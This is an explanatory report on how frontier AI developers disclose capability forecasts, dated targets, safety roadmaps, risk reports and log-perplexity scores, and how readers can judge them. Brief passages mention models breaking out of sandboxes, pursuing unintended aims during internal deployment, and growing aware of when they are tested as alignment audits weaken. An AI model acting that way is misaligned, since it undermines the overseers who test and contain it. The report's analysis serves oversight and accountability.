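# Public disclosure of AI developers' forecasts and capability plans: how to use, require, write and judge it

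## What developers know about coming systems and what outsiders can see

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff know things about coming systems that outsiders don't, such as how an unfinished model scores, how much computing power the company has booked, and how fast they expect their own research to go. Some of this information reaches the public through blog posts, chief executives' essays, safety documents and investor filings. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies.

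### From computing plan to release

Chips, buildings and electricity take years to arrange, so a developer has to decide early how large its future training runs could be. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread out to 2045. Outsiders learned the total late. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the table of contractual obligations was in the company's first confidential draft in June but stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in a week later. The table was part of a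 prospectus, which the company had only because it was about to sell shares.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each piece from the pieces before it. The usual measure of how well it predicts is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so lower is better. Log-perplexity tends to fall along a smooth curve as a developer adds computing power and data. Before paying for a large run, the developer's researchers therefore train small models, fit the curve, and estimate the log-perplexity the large run should reach. They can't tell from the curve which tasks the finished model will be able to do. Outsiders often don't know that a run is under way.

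Then the developer trains the model further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the methods that succeeded more likely. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models are now trained this way, and that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. This makes progress harder for outsiders to track, because they can sometimes estimate the size of a data centre but have no comparable way to judge how well a company does its reinforcement learning. The developer can test every intermediate version directly for abilities in areas such as programming or biology.

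When a version is good enough, the company's own staff start to work with it. This is internal deployment, and it may begin long before a public release or happen without one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an idea of what a company learns in this period: before the launch on 9 November, engineers had already used the model to complete software migrations that they considered infeasible without it. (Fable and Mythos are one model under two names; Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users.)

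Internal deployment also carries risks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, described them in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that testing just before release suits a product like a car, which mainly endangers the people who use it, but that a powerful model can do damage earlier. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue aims its developers never intended while it runs on their own computers. METR therefore asked developers to test models before wide internal use and to forecast what future models would be able to do.

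Most outsiders can't try a model until it is released. A few organizations get access shortly before then, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. This early access can come with tight restrictions. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anyone can run tests after release, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers also keep learning about a model after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a passage in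 Anthropic's prospectus telling investors that some abilities may come to light only after a model is in use.

### The models that METR saw at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 the public got an unusually good measure of the gap between what an AI developer knows and what outsiders can see. METR studied internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the study from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training records, staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

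Three of the unreleased models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to the Indian Express, training ended in July for Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2, released to customers on 9 November, is a variant of Model 3. So roughly two months passed between the end of training and release, and on launch day the newest model on sale was at least one behind Anthropic's newest. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was also stronger at AI research than the version that went on sale.

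Including unreleased models only slightly changed the estimate of how much progress had sped up. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for how many times faster its models were improving than before, and METR, counting the unreleased models, arrived at 1.9. The unreleased models made more difference to the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz concedes that, on the released models alone, one could argue for a single jump with the first Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the unreleased models added, the points fit a steeper line. Someone who had only the public evidence could reasonably have believed in the single jump and planned for the old pace to return.

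Outsiders cannot redo the analysis in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

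### Forecast, target, commitment, measurement, scenario

Developers publish several kinds of information, and readers can easily confuse them. As a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model called Heron on 200 research tasks.

| Kind | Invented sentence | What would make it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "In March Heron completed 40% of the tasks without help." | The test records give another figure, or Heron did have help. |
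| Forecast | "We see a 70% chance that Heron will complete 80% of them by 31 December 2027." | The date passes and Heron is below 80%. (At 70%, one miss proves little.) |
| Target | "We aim to get Heron to 80% by 31 December 2027." | The developer misses it if the date passes first. The sentence is false only if nobody was trying. |
| Commitment | "We will not let staff use Heron until outside testers have had it for 20 working days." | An employee uses it on day 19. |
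| Scenario | "Suppose Heron reaches 80% in 2027. Its developer runs thousands of copies, and a year's research takes a month." | No single event. The scenario fails if one of its steps could not follow from the step before. |

Readers need a fair number of a developer's probability forecasts to judge its forecasting skill. If a developer gives ten different events a 70% chance each, about three of them should fail to happen if its forecasts are well calibrated. A forecast without a probability is easier to mark right or wrong, but it leaves out how sure the developer was.

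Targets and forecasts look alike because both contain a result and a date, but a company may sensibly set a target date that it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of meeting. A reader who mistakes this target for a forecast will plan around something the company considers unlikely.

The trouble with commitments usually lies in their wording, and a commitment with no deadline is very hard to break. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, weeks before it published the results of the model's safety tests. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. Some people argued that it had not broken this promise, because the promise did not require the report to come out alongside the model.

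### Thresholds, risk reports and recursive self-improvement

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, calls for further safeguards or reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document of test results that accompanies the model, applies two such thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

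Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI research, is met when the company observes, or merely expects, that AI will double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the wording through successive documents. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Yet in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. That seems right, but anyone who read only the card would have badly misjudged where Anthropic thought its research was heading.

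A risk report is a developer's periodic published assessment of the dangers its models pose, sometimes with a fuller private version. METR had both versions of Anthropic's August report when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A report's cut-off date matters as much as its verdict. Anthropic's February report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that none of it therefore applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

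Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, but people use the term in two senses. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined it in a September essay as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which includes ordinary help with research. It is well under way in Amodei's sense, but by October it had not happened in the strict sense at Anthropic, where METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A forecast of recursive self-improvement "by 2028" is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

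### Why a developer's forecast is worth having, and why it needs checking

The case for listening to developers is that most research happens inside their laboratories, as McCandlish said, and outsiders struggle to see how fast it is moving. The reaction to METR's report supports his point. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and in this case they were right.

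Evidence from inside a company has limits, though. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has sometimes identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

A developer that describes its coming systems is also addressing investors, engineers, rivals and lawmakers, and each audience can influence what it says. The New Republic describes a share prospectus as part due diligence and part sales pitch. Anthropic's November offering was to raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders, two months after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the dangers are grave, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus played them down and presented recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. Engineers choosing an employer may prefer the laboratory that seems closest to a breakthrough. Rivals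 also read what a developer publishes, which is a reason to publish less. Lawmakers may read a forecast of dangerous abilities as a case for regulation, which the developer may want or fear.

These motives can bias forecasts in different directions, so a reader cannot correct for them by discounting every developer's prediction by a fixed amount. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had, overall, understated the acceleration, although the company might have been expected to exaggerate its progress in the months before a share sale. It is better to have someone outside the company examine the evidence. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

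Someone using a disclosure, such as a biosecurity official who reads that a model may soon cross a threshold, must decide what to prepare and by when. People who require disclosure through a law or contract need wording that a company cannot satisfy with a document that has no useful content. Someone inside the company has to write the disclosure and decide which details would help the official and which would mostly help a competitor. Journalists, analysts and regulators then have to judge the result, often from a public summary that leaves out the best evidence.

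## The targets, forecasts and roadmaps that developers publish

### OpenAI's dated targets

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced target dates for two internal research goals in a livestream. OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as worded in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Altman said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He also said OpenAI might totally fail to reach its goals, but that the public should know about them because their potential consequences were so large.

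Altman and Pachocki did not estimate how likely success was, so these were targets, but people could easily take them for forecasts. A day later, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote of Pachocki's "very specific prediction" about the systems OpenAI expected to have.

The dates were precise to the month, but the goals were vague. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki described the intern as a system that would significantly speed up human research, and the 2028 researcher as one that could run research projects independently. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a description of the researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". None of these accounts gives the size of the projects or a success rate.

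OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. The definition is an improvement on 2025, but a system that completes one in five of these tasks arguably fits it as well as one that completes nine in ten. The timing is a bigger problem, because a developer that writes its definition after seeing the results can choose one that its system meets. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but it could have ruled out the suspicion by publishing the definition a year earlier.

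The 2028 researcher still has no comparable definition, and descriptions of it have changed. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took it to mean an AI that conducts original research from start to finish on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". Both descriptions could fit one system, since a scientist can run a project alone and still answer to a supervisor. But anyone checking the target in April 2028 will need to know how much supervision is allowed.

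OpenAI wrote that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement in public. It also promised to continue being open about its own progress without such a law, but gave no schedule for doing so.

### Forecasts by company leaders

Founders and chief executives also make forecasts in their own names, in essays and interviews. Several now expect something extraordinary within about two years, but they are forecasting different things, even though their forecasts look almost the same in headlines.

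Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that if AI's scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", the world is likely to get "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Counting from publication, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined the phrase as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

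The "if" makes this forecast hard to score. The most carefully measured scaling laws predict log-perplexity, which doesn't determine what a model will be able to do. Amodei relies on a broader version, in which general cognitive ability also rises with computing power. If no "country of geniuses" has appeared by the summer of 2028, he can fairly say that the broader law stopped holding, and the forecast will not have been wrong. The word "likely" also makes the forecast hard to score, because it could mean 55% or 95%.

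Amodei's dates have been fairly steady. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, about five months earlier than the window in his essay.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) much further. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. At Davos that January, he had said AGI was five to ten years away, which meant 2031 to 2036. In the spring he said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026) compared the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.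 By October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. In nine months, the near end of his range had moved about three years earlier and the far end about seven.

Some of this movement probably reflects real evidence. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools. But according to the same article, he has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His definition of AGI may also have changed. In January he wanted it to include physical skill, up to the level of elite athletes, and said robotics was a long way off. The reports from October mention only cognitive abilities. If he no longer counts physical skill, his forecast is earlier partly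 because the goal is easier. Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for today's AI, agreed with the January forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A pass would be spectacular, but it would be evidence about only one kind of ability, and his definition requires all of them. The test would also be awkward to run, because there is far less text from before 1912 than developers now use to train a model.

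Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has come closest to making a forecast that somebody could score. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as one that can also achieve exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50% figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he gave a provisional 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

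Even Legg's forecasts are ambiguous. "Before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027. "By 2028" may mean the same thing, or it may include all of 2028. If so, Legg later gave a higher probability to a shorter period, and his view changed by more than 15 points. He has also proposed a two-part test. The system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Someone would have to choose the tasks. A scorer would also need to know whether the forecast refers to the date a system is finished or the date it passes, because a system finished in December 2027 couldn't pass until 2028.

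Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts show why definitions matter. Hassabis's AGI is roughly what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, that gap would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, but Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029. Unless Legg has since shortened the gap, these two founders of the same laboratory disagree by several years, although their headline dates match.

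The forecasts by Hassabis and Legg are also best treated as personal views from well-informed people, since Google DeepMind has not adopted either as its own. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Counterpoint Research's *Google AI strategy is in its own discovery loop*, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head in August. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu still regards AGI as the laboratory's guiding ambition and says there is no universally agreed definition of it. The article mentions no date for achieving AGI.

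Some leaders' statements barely count as forecasts. Pachocki said in the October 2025 livestream that it was "possible" that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was less than a decade away. Because he said only that it was possible, his statement couldn't be proved false even if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2035.

Staff sometimes make bolder forecasts than their leaders. An article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), describes an October report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin in three to twelve months. They know the work well and may speak more freely than an executive. But Gladstone chose whom to interview, and the forecast is of little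 use unless readers know what the specialists meant by "full".

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

A developer can also publish a plan of its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and added a duty to maintain a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap covers four areas:

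- security, which means preventing the theft or sabotage of models
- safeguards against dangerous use
- alignment, which means making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord
- policy, which means proposals for lawmakers

On 19 October Anthropic listed these goals:

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publish a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
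| Safeguards | Build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products | 1 January 2027 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy | Publish a proposal for dealing with the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
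| Security | Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Some of these goals are much harder to meet than others. Anthropic can meet the January policy goal by publishing an explanation of why it has no proposal. People could disagree about how many improvements make a strong majority under the security goal. The goal for central records is demanding because "all" leaves little room for partial success.

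Alignment, the area that deals most directly with whether models can be trusted, is now the only one of the four without a dated goal. Anthropic had one, with a target of 1 October, but retired it on 19 October while it considers which goals would work best. It still promises to publish each new version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it.

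Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will openly grade its own progress on them. Anthropic may also change the goals, though it says it will try to avoid making one less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. It keeps a dated log of changes, usually with reasons, and an archive of earlier versions, which make the Roadmap unusually easy to follow over time.

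Anthropic removes some details from the public version to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. The full text goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This internal readership matters because Anthropic wants the Roadmap to work as a "forcing function", a public deadline that makes departments cooperate on work they might otherwise postpone. It also lets many people notice if the public version is misleading.

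In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked it to promise minimum staffing or spending for the goals. They still thought the Roadmap valuable, because concrete near-term steps let outsiders judge whether the company's plans are realistic. They also noted that the same revision dropped an implied commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable.

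#### Forecasts inside the Roadmap

The Roadmap is mostly about safety work, but it contains a few forecasts of capability, some of them easy to overlook. Anthropic writes that it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. This statement is important for governments, but it would be far more useful with a probability, since "plausible" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% one.

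The log of changes also contains a forecast. On 5 May Anthropic explained why it was postponing part of a security project, and said it doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". Amodei gave almost the same window a month later in his essay, which many more people would have seen.

Old forecasts can also stay on the page after the plans around them have changed. The "early 2027" passage is identical in Anthropic's 5 May and October versions. The October version still refers to alignment work as one of the goals "listed above", although Anthropic had removed that goal from the list. A nearby heading reads "potential advances in the next few months", but the most recent date in that part of the document is 22 February. A reader in October couldn't tell whether Anthropic had reviewed these forecasts and still agreed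 with them or had just left them there. Putting a calendar date beside each forecast, along with the date it was last reviewed, would solve this.

### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had one by March 2026. Most statements in these frameworks describe the precautions a company will take if a model reaches a certain level of ability. They don't forecast when that will happen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, starts from the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions.

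Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an exception because a forecast can be enough to meet it. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress and thinks it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

Anthropic defines the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Anthropic must compare the rate of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help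 from AI. This is more exact than anything in the leaders' essays. But Anthropic has not disclosed the forecast it uses in the rule, or how confident it has to be before it "expects" a doubling. These omissions matter because Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models when it announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. This is one of the few published rules that could let outsiders learn about a dangerous model before its release.

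Each risk report must include a part called "Looking forward", but the policy requires this part to cover only Anthropic's plans to monitor and reduce the risks. Anthropic could meet that requirement without forecasting what its next models will be able to do. In January 2025, METR had already urged developers to make such forecasts.

Google DeepMind publishes a long report when it releases a major model. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages in the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and 14 in the model card, which summarises the model's properties. According to ixbt.com, the company judged in the report that the risk of accelerating AI research was low "for now". That phrase implies that the risk will rise but gives no indication of when.

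In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. He added that Google would be a couple of models further on by the time people saw the video. His remarks are compatible with the safety report if he meant ordinary help with research, but someone who heard only Brin would have expected much faster change than someone who read only the report. The report deserves more weight because it had to include evidence, although part of that evidence was a survey of only 12 senior staff.

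### Risk factors and spending plans

A company that sells shares to the public must include a risk factors section in its prospectus, describing what could go wrong. This section helps to protect the company from later complaints that it hid a danger, so companies tend to list many possibilities and rarely give a date or a probability. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, which would be true whether the chance was 5% or 95%. It later announced that it had met the threshold.

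In the financial pages, by contrast, Anthropic had to give amounts and dates for its computing bills. An investor can look up what the company must pay by September 2027, but not what it expects its models to do by then.

Mint reports that Alphabet will spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that he eventually wanted to add one gigawatt a week. These plans are easier to check than a promise of an automated researcher, because outsiders can count buildings and power connections. But they are weak evidence about capabilities, since a company may spend heavily on an outcome that it considers uncertain.

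### Whether safety plans are more detailed than capability plans

Anthropic has published five dated safety goals and a log of every change, but its statements about future capabilities are a few sentences that rely on "plausible", "likely" and "may". There are good reasons for the difference. A company can decide to write a policy proposal by December, but it can't decide that a model will have a certain ability by then. Publishing how it plans to reach that ability would also help its rivals, which was Sam McCandlish's argument for the redactions in METR's report.

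In October 2025, OpenAI named a month for each of its two capability targets. The Decoder's account of its safety strategy describes five layers, from an AI's basic values to the security of the whole system, but gives no dates for them. A year later, OpenAI promised to slow or stop development if it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, but it did not say what level of risk would be unacceptable.

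Public safety roadmaps with dates remain rare. Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's, but there is little sign that any has. Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines it alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a report accompanies a particular model and doesn't replace a plan. Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to have published either a dated list of safety goals like Anthropic's or a capability target as specific as OpenAI's. Someone preparing for what these companies might release next has to rely mostly on their past models, their spending and what their executives say in interviews.

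The main forms of disclosure differ in what they give a reader to check:

| Form | Main audience | Date given | Probability given | Definition given | Update promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research targets | General public | September 2026 and March 2028 | None | For the intern, only when OpenAI announced success; for the researcher, a loose description | Yes, without a schedule |
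| Amodei's essay | Policymakers | About mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold | "Likely" | Yes, in an earlier essay | No schedule |
| Hassabis's forecast of AGI | General public | 2028 or 2029 | None for the range | All human cognitive abilities, with one proposed test | No schedule |
| Legg's forecast of minimal AGI | General public | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional | Typical human cognitive tasks, with a proposed test | No schedule |
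| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public; staff, board and Trust see the full text | A date for each current goal, none for alignment | None for goals; "plausible" for automated research | Varies from goal to goal | Yes, on whether it achieves each goal |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Public; many staff see fuller versions | No date required for future capabilities | None required | Yes, for capability thresholds | Every three to six months |
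| Risk factors in a prospectus | Investors | Rarely | Rarely; usually "may" or "could" | Often in a separate document | In later filings |

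## How to read the measurements behind a forecast

In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Google DeepMind, in the same month, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about individual employees' productivity, the second is about test scores, and the third is about a different company.

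All of these are leading indicators, quantities measured now that people use to predict later capabilities. They are the best public evidence behind developers' forecasts that something is "plausible" or "likely", but most are easy to misread.

### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity is available earliest, because a developer can estimate it before pretraining begins and measure it as soon as pretraining ends. OpenAI published its scores in November 2026 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that all developers should share this number, and acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

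A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a test text of *N* tokens, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this number. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric average of the token probabilities, which low values pull down sharply. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric average is 0.3.

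The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which Pachocki doesn't state in the body of the post. Base *e* is the sensible reading, because he treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which AI researchers normally compute with natural logarithms. In base 2, a score of 0.99 would mean an average probability of 50% instead of 37%. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase.

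| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Start of a window in which he expects further "transformative capabilities" |
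| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | End of that window |

The rise in per-token probability from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and a model that resolves open mathematical problems is larger than it looks, because it compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens of typical code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does, because *e* to the power of 100 × 0.23 is roughly ten billion. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 multiplies the probability by about another 400.

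Pachocki extrapolates his forecast about the 0.68 to 0.70 window from what happened at 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting solutions one after another. He thinks a similar jump is conceivable in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He also expects that in the new window, current methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of when they are being tested. He admits he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be.

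This would be hard to score as a forecast, because the window has no date and almost any impressive new ability could count as transformative. It is more useful as a trigger. A developer can see that a model has reached 0.70 before anyone has worked out what to test it for, and could start its most careful testing then. (Pachocki goes further and proposes common limits that developers would agree not to cross until their monitoring improves.) OpenAI can presumably also estimate from its scaling curves when a planned run will reach 0.70. The post doesn't include that date, which would help a government far more than the window does.

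#### What the score leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of log-perplexity. Developers use different test sets and different mixtures of training data, so their scores aren't comparable. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made outside pretraining. His main example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its score. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. It must be above 0, because some of what a programmer types, such as the name of a variable, is arbitrary. Near that limit, a small drop in the score may accompany a large improvement in ability.

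The omission of later training is probably the most serious of these for someone who wants early warning. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post on the disclosure, observed that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time OpenAI introduced reasoning models and its products became much more capable. Anyone watching only log-perplexity would have thought the company had stopped making progress. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, although GPT-5.5 came much later. So a falling score is a reason to expect new abilities, but they can also appear while the score stays flat.

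Part of that flat stretch might come from how OpenAI measured it. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and changing it changes the score even if the model's skill stays the same. Suppose a model gives a 1,000-byte file a total log-probability of −270. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, the log-perplexity is 270/300 = 0.90. If another tokenizer cuts it into 250, the score is 270/250 = 1.08, which looks much worse. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were.

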